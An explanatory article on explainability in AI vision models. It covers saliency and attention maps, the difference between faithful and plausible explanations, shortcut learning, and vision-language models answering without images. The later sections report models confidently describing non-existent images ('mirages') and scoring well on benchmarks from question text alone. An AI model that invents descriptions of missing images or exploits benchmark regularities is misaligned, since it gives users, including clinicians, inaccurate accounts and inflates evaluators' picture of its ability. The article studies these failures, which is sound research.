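# The dissociation between explainability and task performance in AI vision models

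## What do "visual strategy", "saliency map" and "attention map" mean?

An AI vision model is a computer program that takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an object, a diagnosis or a description. Engineers train the model by giving it many images, usually with the right answers, while an automatic procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the model's answers are right. Because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, it may be highly accurate without its makers knowing which parts of an image its answers depend on. Explainability researchers try to find out, most often by drawing a heatmap over the image. Explainability and task performance do not always go together. For example, a model can name an object correctly while relying on parts of the picture that a person would ignore. A heatmap can also look sensible while marking parts that had no influence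 on the answer.

### Models and accuracy

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers apply more filters to the output of earlier ones. This produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, where high numbers mark the locations of a complex pattern, perhaps a paw or a wheel.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) later introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies to images a design that had succeeded with text. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch into a list of numbers (an embedding) and processes the sequence of embeddings much as a language model processes words. It adds one extra entry to the sequence, the class token, and computes its answer from that token's final state. A ViT has to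 learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas a CNN has the neighbourhood structure of an image built into every layer. Even the lowest layers of a ViT can combine information from opposite corners of the image.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the standard design, in which a projector connects a vision encoder to a language model by converting patch embeddings into the language model's format. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the language model receives the converted patches as if they were words. A VLM may get some answers right from the wording of the question alone, so the same paper also runs each test without the images and reports the difference.

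Accuracy is the share of test images, which are kept out of training, for which the model's answer matches the label. The usual test for object recognition is ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' largest model reached 88.55% on ImageNet and 61.7% on ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, so accuracy depends on the test set as well as the model. Accuracy also doesn't measure how a model reaches its answers. If every cow in the test set stands on grass, a model that detects cows by their shape and one that detects them by the grass can have the same accuracy. Grass would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but fails when conditions change.

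### Visual strategy

The two cow detectors differ in their visual strategy. A visual strategy is which parts and properties of an image an observer, human or machine, uses to reach an answer, and how it combines them. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) divides this into where the important features are and how the observer integrates them into a decision. For instance, two observers might both use a bird's beak and wings, but one needs to see both while the other needs only one of them.

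To measure the "where" in people, Fel and colleagues used ClickMe, an online game. A player marks the parts of a picture that seem important for recognising the object, those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network predicts the object from them. Each pixel's value in the resulting human importance map is the probability that players click it. Other researchers build such maps from eye tracking. To measure the "how", Fel and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which 199 participants saw images for 400 milliseconds, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels revealed, and judged whether each showed an animal.

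Human alignment is how closely a model's map matches a human importance map. Fel and colleagues measured it by rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. People do not agree perfectly with one another, so the score is the model's correlation divided by a human ceiling of 0.66, the average correlation between maps from random halves of the ClickMe players. A model whose maps correlated with the human maps at 0.33 would score 50%.

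### Three recipes for a saliency map

Researchers can't ask a model to click on the parts of an image that mattered, so they use a saliency map, also called an attribution map. This is a heatmap, computed from a trained model, that scores how much each image region is supposed to have mattered to one output. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) gives a general definition: an attribution method takes a model and an input and returns one number for each input variable, with higher numbers for more important variables. This definition leaves open what "important" means, and different methods define it differently.

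**The gradient.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a model simple enough to read directly. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network computes nothing so simple, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. The map takes their absolute size and, for a colour image, keeps the largest value across the colour channels $k$:

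$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I = I_0}$$

The map shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score, a description close to the one in *SmoothGrad* (2017). One backward pass through the network is enough to compute it. The score's derivative describes only tiny changes, so it may not predict what would happen if a whole object disappeared.

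**Grad-CAM.** The method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on a CNN's feature maps instead of its pixels. It normally uses the last convolutional layer, which is deep enough to respond to things like object parts and still keeps the layout of the image. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$, and $Z$ for the number of positions in the grid. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

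$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The result marks the places where features that raise the class score are strongly present. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because these probably belong to other categories in the picture. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks they used, and software stretches it to the size of the image.

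**Random masking.** Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, treat the model as a sealed box. Their method hides random parts of the image $I$, records the model's score $f$ each time, and repeats this with many masks $M$. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the expected score over those masks that leave it visible, which $N$ sampled masks approximate:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

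Here $\odot$ means multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes each number in the map more simply as the mean prediction when the image includes that pixel. To make a mask, RISE draws a small grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarges it smoothly and shifts it at random. Switching pixels on and off individually would make the number of possible masks astronomical, and small scattered changes can make a model's score jump erratically. A pixel that makes no difference to the model receives the average score over all masks, not zero, so only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful.

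Saliency methods can measure the effect of slightly changing a pixel, the presence of a useful feature or the effect of removing a large region. Because these are different quantities, the three maps for one image can disagree even when each is computed correctly. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers still don't agree on what saliency maps are for. The methods also share a limit, stressed by Fel, that a heatmap shows which parts of an image matter to the model's output but not what the model uses there. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could reflect the stripes, the outline or the colour, so even a perfect saliency map would describe only part of a visual strategy.

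### Attention maps

An attention map has a different origin. It displays numbers that a transformer computes anyway while it processes the image. In the scheme that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for text, the model derives three lists of numbers from every item in the sequence (here, every patch): a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with all the keys, converts the results into weights, and uses the weights to mix the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key:

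$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $j$ receives when the model updates its representation of patch $i$. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes each row sum to one. For example, it turns the comparison scores 2, 1 and 0 into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A model performs this operation many times. The ViT-Large of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 24 layers, each with 16 parallel attention operations, called heads. An image 224 pixels wide yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, plus the class token, so every head produces a table of 197 by 197 weights. That makes roughly 15 million weights for a single image, which an attention map must reduce to 196 numbers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used attention rollout, which averages the weights over all heads in a layer and then multiplies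 the tables of successive layers together. The map shows the resulting weights from the output token back to the patches. The calculation leaves out the values $V$, which hold the content being mixed, and the other computations between attention steps.

The words "saliency" and "attention" can mislead readers who know them from the study of human vision. In that field, something is salient if it catches the eye, like a red berry among leaves, but a pixel can score high in a model's saliency map without being conspicuous. Fel and colleagues use "saliency" both for human data from eye tracking and mouse clicks and for a network's gradients, and only the context shows which they mean. Human attention is a mental process of selecting some things over others, while attention in a transformer is the arithmetic weighting described above, and a large weight does not show that the model has noticed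 anything.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations of language models, and the distinction applies just as well to heatmaps of images. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, although the highlighted text played no part in the decision.

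According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, a saliency map should identify all regions that substantially influence the model's output, and no others. A neat-looking map can fail by leaving regions out. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) gives an example from a model that recognises hand signs. Maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, closely followed the fingers, while ordinary Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and somewhat beyond. When the researchers showed the model only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average. They concluded that the model also used the rest of the hand, and that the blurrier Grad-CAM maps described the model's behaviour better. Some of the fall may come from the masking itself, since a picture with most of its content blanked out is unlike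 ordinary training data.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a completely faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they must use proxies to measure faithfulness. These proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

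### Human evidence, highlighted evidence and the evidence that counts

"Evidence" can therefore mean the parts of an image that people use, the parts that a map highlights, or the parts that the model's output depends on. Researchers infer what people use from their clicks and gaze, and they compute the highlights with a formula. Finding out what the output depends on requires changing the image or the model's internal state and measuring how the output changes. Human alignment compares the highlights with the parts people use, while faithfulness compares the highlights with the parts the output depends on.

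A toy model makes the difference concrete. Let $c$ and $g$ be the visible fractions of a cow and of the grass around it, from 0 to 1, and let the model's "cow" score be

$$S = 10\,\min(g,\,0.5) + 0.1\,c$$

This model relies almost entirely on grass, but half of the grass is enough. In the full photograph, both fractions equal 1, and the score is 5.1.

| | Cow | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| People's clicks | 1 | 0 |
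| Gradient map | 0.1 | 0 |
| Random-masking map, each region hidden half the time | 2.6 | 5.05 |
| Score lost when the region disappears | 0.1 | 5.0 |

The gradient map gives the grass a zero because a tiny change in the amount of grass doesn't affect the score as long as more than half of it shows. The map marks only the cow, as people do, so the two agree perfectly. Yet removing the cow barely changes the score, while removing the grass makes it collapse. Now take a second model with the score $S = 5.1\,c$, which uses only the cow. It also gives the photograph 5.1, and its gradient map also marks only the cow, so it agrees with the clicks just as perfectly. We therefore can't tell the two models apart by how well their maps match the clicks. The match would be evidence about the model only if someone had shown separately that the map was faithful. Random masking correctly ranks the grass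 first in the grass-based model, and would therefore score worse on human alignment.

Petsiuk and colleagues raised this objection to the common practice of scoring maps by how well they pick out the labelled object. If a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that correctly shows the road scores lower. Inferring what a model used from its map is also unreliable. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a saliency method for VLMs, reports cases in which the model answered correctly while its map diverged from human attention. In one example, the map marked the surface and lines of a sports court, while people had concentrated on the players. The model may have used the lines, which are good evidence of which sport is being played, or the map may be wrong. Painting out the lines and asking the question again would help to decide between the two.

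## How can a model be right using evidence a person would not use?

Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs, each showing a cow or a camel. In 950 of them, the animal stands on its usual ground, grass for cows and sand for camels. In the other 50, the cows stand on sand and the camels on grass. A "ground model" answers "cow" whenever there is grass and "camel" whenever there is sand. An "animal model" uses only the animal's body and is right 95% of the time on any ground. Both models get 950 photographs right.

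Suppose an editor reverses every background, so that 950 animals stand on the wrong ground. The ground model's accuracy falls to 5%, while the animal model's stays at 95%.

| | Ground model | Animal model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 original photographs | 95% | 95% |
| The 950 with the usual ground | 100% | 95% |
| The 50 with the unusual ground | 0% | 95% |
| All 1,000 with the background reversed | 5% | 95% |

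The models already differed on the original test, but only on 50 of its 1,000 photographs, so the average over the full set hides the difference. If every cow had stood on grass and every camel on sand, no analysis of the models' errors could have revealed it.

Grass and a cow's body are redundant cues because each predicts the same answer. Many visual strategies therefore lead to the same answers, and we cannot infer which one a model uses from its accuracy. If $q$ is the share of photographs with the usual ground, the ground model's accuracy equals $q$, while the animal model's accuracy is 95% whatever $q$ is. An ordinary test measures accuracy at only one value of $q$, usually the same as in the training data, because the test images come from the same collection. Researchers have built benchmarks with swapped backgrounds to measure accuracy at other values of $q$.

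Training does not favour the animal over the ground either, since any cue that reduces errors will do. If many of the animals are small or half hidden, so that their bodies identify only 90% of them, the ground is the better cue in that collection. A model can also combine the two. Suppose that each cue is right 95% of the time, that the cues err independently, and that cows and camels are equally common. When both cues indicate a cow, the probability of a cow is

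$$\frac{0.95^2}{0.95^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 99.7\%$$

Training can therefore favor using both kinds of evidence. Real models often do use both, and their accuracy on new backgrounds would fall between those of the two models that each use only one kind.

### Texture and shape

Redundant cues also occur within a single object. In an ordinary photograph, either a cat's outline or its fur may be enough to identify it. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues separated these cues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Most combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The researchers started from pictures that all four CNNs in the study classified correctly. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and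 chose one of 16 categories.

Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time. The model usually chose the texture, calling the elephant-skinned cat an elephant, and this preference could not be seen from its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

This percentage, known as shape bias, measures a preference. It leaves out every answer that matched neither cue, so a model could have a high shape bias and still be poor at recognising shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes this criticism, and adds that a model, like a person, may be good at using both cues. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports figures that illustrate the criticism. When the images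 showed an object's outline without shading or other signs of depth, five leading networks gave the shape's category in 35% of trials and the texture's in 27%, so by the usual calculation they slightly preferred shape. People told to name the shape succeeded in 87% of trials, and people told to name the texture succeeded in 56%. The networks had no such instructions, so the comparison is imperfect, but even their shape and texture answers combined made up only about 61% of trials.

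Shape information can also be local, such as the curve of a horn, or global, such as the arrangement of head, trunk and legs. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* recounts earlier experiments by the same group, in which CNNs classified a teapot with a golf-ball surface by its texture and did badly on glass ornaments that people recognised easily. The researchers then altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. When they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many pieces of the edge, the networks gave the same labels as before, while people mostly failed to recognise the objects. When they kept the overall shape but altered the edges, people had no trouble and the networks failed. The networks had therefore used only local shape to classify the original silhouettes.

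In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a much larger comparison, covering more than 200 networks, in the journal *iScience*. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), an article in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, which keep only the outline. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. In a further set, many small copies of an object filled the picture, which preserved its details but not its large outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

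Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports that the study attributes the gap to a structural difference between networks and people, not to a lack of data or scale. Kayyam (2026), who works at the chip company BrainChip, similarly argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that the texture bias of purely feed-forward CNNs comes partly from their architecture and that more data will not remove it.

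Results from other tests make it hard to claim that AI models in general rely on texture. *Visual Anagrams* uses pairs of images made from the same local pieces, arranged to look like two different kinds of object. A model scores on a pair only if it labels both images correctly. A model that only registers which textures are present can't do this, because it has the same evidence for both images. Among 86 models, the best were vision transformers that had learned without labels or by matching images with captions, including DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that such transformers respond to the global arrangement of parts, while CNNs and transformers trained on ordinary category labels do not. Since transformers appear in both groups, architecture alone cannot explain the difference.

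The amount of training data also matters. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and over a thousand models on objects with outlines broken into fragments. People remained accurate with very little of the outline, but most models performed near chance. The exceptions had trained on very large collections of images.

These findings are compatible with the New York study, since a model can be sensitive to the arrangement of parts and still recognise fewer silhouettes than a person. Photographs contain few solid black figures, so a network trained on them may fail on silhouettes partly because the type of picture is unfamiliar. Visual anagrams reduce this problem by keeping the textures. The safest conclusion is that recognising objects by local detail is common and was nearly universal among the CNNs of the 2010s, while some newer models also use the whole shape,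 though less well than people.

### Small patches and a few pixels

Local detail would not produce high accuracy unless it were informative. Brendel and Bethge measured how informative it is in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). They altered a ResNet-50 so that each of its local outputs depended on a patch of at most 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a standard image. Their model, BagNet, computes a score $s_c(p)$ for every class $c$ from every patch $p$, and then takes the average over all $N$ patches:

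$$S_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} s_c(p)$$

The formula does not include the positions of the patches, so cutting the picture into these patches and shuffling them would not change the total. BagNet therefore cannot detect whether an animal's head is attached to its body.

BagNet nonetheless ranked the correct category among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With patches of only 17 by 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the CNN whose success in 2012 made neural networks the standard approach to object recognition. Because the total score is a simple average, the patches that contributed most are easy to find. For the tench, a freshwater fish, these included fingers against a greenish background, because many of the photographs show an angler holding up the catch.

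BagNet is built so that it can't use the global arrangement of an image's parts. Its success shows that ImageNet can be largely solved without that information, but ordinary networks may solve it differently. Brendel and Bethge did find that some of the standard CNNs of the time behaved much like BagNet. For example, VGG-16 still recognised most images after the researchers scrambled their layout but kept their textures.

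In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues studied ordinary networks, first on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Their procedure removes pixels step by step, each time choosing those that the model's confidence depends on least, and stops when removing more would push the confidence below a threshold. The remaining pixels are called a sufficient input subset. Networks remained confident and correct with 95% of an image masked, which left about 50 scattered pixels in which people could recognise nothing.

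The researchers called this overinterpretation, which is when a model gives a confident answer from pixels that make no sense to a person. To test whether the few remaining pixels carried information about the category, they trained new networks from scratch on those pixels alone. These networks were nearly as accurate on similarly reduced test images as networks trained on full images. Random subsets of the same size worked much less well. On ImageNet, some of the sufficient pixels lay along the image border, away from the object.

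Two reservations apply. First, an existing network had chosen the pixels, so their positions, as well as their colours, might help to reveal its answer. Second, a subset can be sufficient without being everything that the model uses. In the toy model of the previous section, either the left or the right half of the grass was enough for nearly the full score. Similarly, a network that recognises a ship from 50 pixels may also recognise it from many other sets of 50, including some on the hull. Carter and colleagues showed that a network can answer confidently without sensible-looking evidence, but it may also use more sensible evidence when given the full image.

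### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In the examples so far, the unusual cues worked on the test images and failed only on artificial images made by researchers. In medicine, such cues can fail when a model is used at a different hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, many developers took training X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the diagnosis.

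DeGrave and colleagues trained models on data of this kind and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The models got 0.995 on held-out images from the same sources, but only about 0.7 on images from other hospitals.

To find the cause, the researchers computed saliency maps and trained a second network to alter X-rays so that a model would classify them as infected or uninfected. Both methods highlighted features outside the lungs, including the edges of the image, the position of the shoulders, and the letters that radiographers place beside the body to mark left and right. Swapping these markers between images also changed the models' scores. The markers are a shortcut because they show nothing about a patient's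 lungs, but their style differs between hospitals and so between the two sources.

Shortcuts may not explain the whole fall from 0.995 to 0.7. Patients in another hospital may be less severely ill, or the equipment may differ, so even a model that used only the lungs would probably lose some accuracy. The developers could not have detected the shortcuts with the original test, because its images had the same markers as the training images.

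### Correct answers with no image at all

For vision-language models, the text of the question is another source of redundancy. A question about an X-ray may mention the patient's age and symptoms, and the answer options in a multiple-choice test can also contain clues to the answer. In the extreme case, the model answers correctly without any image.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as an answer that describes an image when there is none, without any sign of uncertainty. To measure how common mirages are, they wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as what kind of tissue a slide shows, and sent them without images to models that included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described non-existent images in over 60% of their answers. When asked about the missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue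 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both in textbook detail. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as many test prompts do, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. The models pointed out the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces.

A model that invents a description of an image can still answer the question correctly. Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two generations of Google's Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) on six established benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were medical or biological: VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The others were MMMU-Pro, which has questions from 30 academic subjects, and the video tests Video-MMMU and Video-MME. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. The models averaged 70–80%. Across the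 benchmarks, scores ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

A ratio of this kind makes the effect look larger than it is, because guessing also earns points. The VQA-RAD questions in the study have yes-or-no answers, so a coin would get about half of them right. If a model's accuracy with images were 75%, the coin's mirage score would be 67%. For three models and three benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues give counts of the questions that each model answered correctly without an image, which allow a fairer comparison:

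| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 25% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 25% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 20% |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 20% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 20% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% |
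| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 20% |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 20% |

All nine results without images are well above chance, so the text carries information about the answers, but the images matter too. On MedXpertQA-MM, accuracy without images is between 49% and 75% of accuracy with them. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both accuracies lowers that range to between 31% and 64%. The counts also conflict with the paper's statement that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. For Gemini-3-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, accuracy was 37.9% without images and rose by 39.9 percentage points with them.

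Most of the test prompts referred to an image and required the model to choose one of the options, so a model that followed its instructions had to choose one even when the image was missing. The scores therefore measure how much can be inferred from the text. The separate test with 200 questions is better evidence that models fail to mention a missing image on their own.

The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it outperformed all the leading multimodal models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The model was older than the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers beforehand, but unlike the radiologists,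 it had trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. It scored well without learning to diagnose chest X-rays, which means that the wording and structure of the questions are strongly related to the correct answers.

Test designers have long known about this risk, and they often check for it by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this check with leaving the image out without comment. They tested GPT-5.1 both ways on the same questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, and it was less accurate on all three when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess relies on the obvious content of the question, while a model that proceeds as if an image were present also exploits hidden regularities of the benchmark. They acknowledge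 that they inferred this mechanism from behaviour, and they compared the two methods on only one model. The instruction to guess might also make the model more cautious. Whatever the cause, asking models to guess seems to miss some of the questions they can answer from the text. MMMU-Pro is an example, since its designers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, which deletes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without its image. It removed 74–77% of the questions in the three benchmarks. Many of these deletions must be due to luck. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$ of the questions. Accuracy with images was much lower on the remaining questions in most cases. On MicroVQA, for example, it fell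 to between 15% and 23%, which is close to chance. The remaining questions include those whose text points to a wrong answer, so low scores on them do not measure visual ability in general. The filter also changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks, which matters to anyone who chooses a model by its rank.

### Answering from the text or from a false image

Two processes could lead to the same mirage. A model might work out the answer from the text and add a description of an image afterwards. Or the text might produce internal states like those a real image would produce, and the answer might depend on them. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) call the first process "textual biases" and the second "spurious images". They also ask whether something similar happens when the model receives an image but may not be using it.

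The output alone cannot show this, so they needed an indirect label. They had the model answer each question with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model's response without the image was that it could not answer, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like". They then had a language model rephrase each question four times, and looked for cases where one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not. This gave them pairs with the same image and almost the same question, which makes it harder to tell the two labels apart by topic or vocabulary.

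The researchers next trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal activations. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the label. Two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, provided enough data. On the paired examples, a linear probe on the main stream of activations was 57% to 75% accurate, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was 45% to 67% accurate. A probe that used the difference between the activations with and without the image reached up to 97%. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had also defined the labels by comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

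The case for two processes rests on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much the text of a question $Q$ helps a model towards the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$ such as "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset)$$

They named this the Prior Harnessing Index. A positive value means the text makes the correct answer more probable. They also had GPT-5-mini judge whether a person would need the image to answer.

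| | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage-like cases where a person would need the image | 98% | 58% | 50% |
| Average PHI for Ovis | −0.41 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| Probe accuracy for Ovis | 75% | 65% | 68% |
| Probe accuracy for Qwen | 72% | 58% | 57% |

With natural logarithms, a PHI of 1.20 means that the question's text makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD, a set of short radiology questions, the text makes the correct answer about a third less probable. The text gives little help in answering, yet mirage-like responses are common on this benchmark and the probes detect them best. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that most VQA-RAD mirages involve spurious images, and that the other two benchmarks mix both processes, which makes a single probe less accurate.

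This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is indirect. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained separate probes on the questions that people could and could not answer from the text. The probes did not improve, as they should have if this division matched the two processes. The researchers attributed this to a difference between what a person needs from an image and what a model needs. They also found traces of mirages only in the language model, not in the part that processes the image and passes its output to the language model. The labels are also uncertain, because a model may use the image properly on a yes-or-no question and still give the same answer it gave without the image. The researchers describe their findings as correlational and say that confirming the two processes would require intervening on the activations.

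If the hypothesis is right, the remedy depends on the process. Removing telltale wording from the training and test questions would help against textual biases but do little against spurious images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) instead changes the training objective so that models decline to answer when they lack a valid image. It covers ten base models, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3. The remaining mirages occurred mainly where valid and wrong images were hard to tell apart, and how often models declined valid questions varied between training runs. A human check also found that both AI judges in the study had overestimated how often mirages occurred. This is a reason for caution about the 60% figure of Asadi and colleagues, who used GPT-5 as their judge. Their models all date from 2025, and neither that figure nor the benchmark scores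 should be assumed to apply to later models without a new test.

### When is an unfamiliar cue valid evidence?

A person's way of recognising things is not the only correct one, so some of these models may not be defective. They may be using real evidence that people overlook. Carter and colleagues made this point about their own results, since the scattered pixels are real statistical patterns in the benchmark and are enough for high accuracy on it.

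In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed that such patterns can help classify real photographs. They changed each CIFAR-10 training image very slightly, so that an existing network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen category, and then labelled it with that category. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, and a dog might have the label "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The only useful thing it could have learned from the training images was the faint patterns, so the patterns in a dog image labelled "cat" must also occur in real photographs of cats.

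In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the retina. It could tell men from women with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97, although eye doctors had not known that the retina showed the difference. The result was the same for British and American patients, but the training images came from the same two sources.

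The retina network and the COVID-19 models of DeGrave and colleagues both used cues that a specialist would not have used, and both were nearly perfect on images like those in their training data. Such scores cannot show whether a cue is valid. DeGrave and colleagues also tested their models on images from other hospitals, and the scores fell sharply. The retinal cue would need the same kind of test, on patients from a source that had contributed no training images. A valid alternative cue is one whose relation to the answer holds wherever people intend to use the model. For a cue $z$, an answer $y$ and a setting $e$, such as a hospital or a type of camera, the condition is that

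$$P_e(y \mid z)$$

stays roughly the same for every setting $e$ in the intended range. A shortcut meets this condition in the training and test data but breaks it somewhere else in the range. In the test with cows and camels, assuming equal numbers of each, the probability of a cow given grass is 95% in the original photographs and 5% after the reversal. The probability of a cow given a cow's body does not change.

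This condition does not depend on whether people would use the cue. Familiar cues can fail it too. For example, a person who sees a large blurred animal in a desert may say "camel" because of the sand. Whether a cue meets the condition also depends on the intended use. Elephant skin is excellent evidence of an elephant in a wildlife reserve but useless in a museum of bronze statues. The faint patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues work on ordinary photographs but fail when someone deliberately manipulates the images, so they may be acceptable for sorting holiday pictures but dangerous in a security system.

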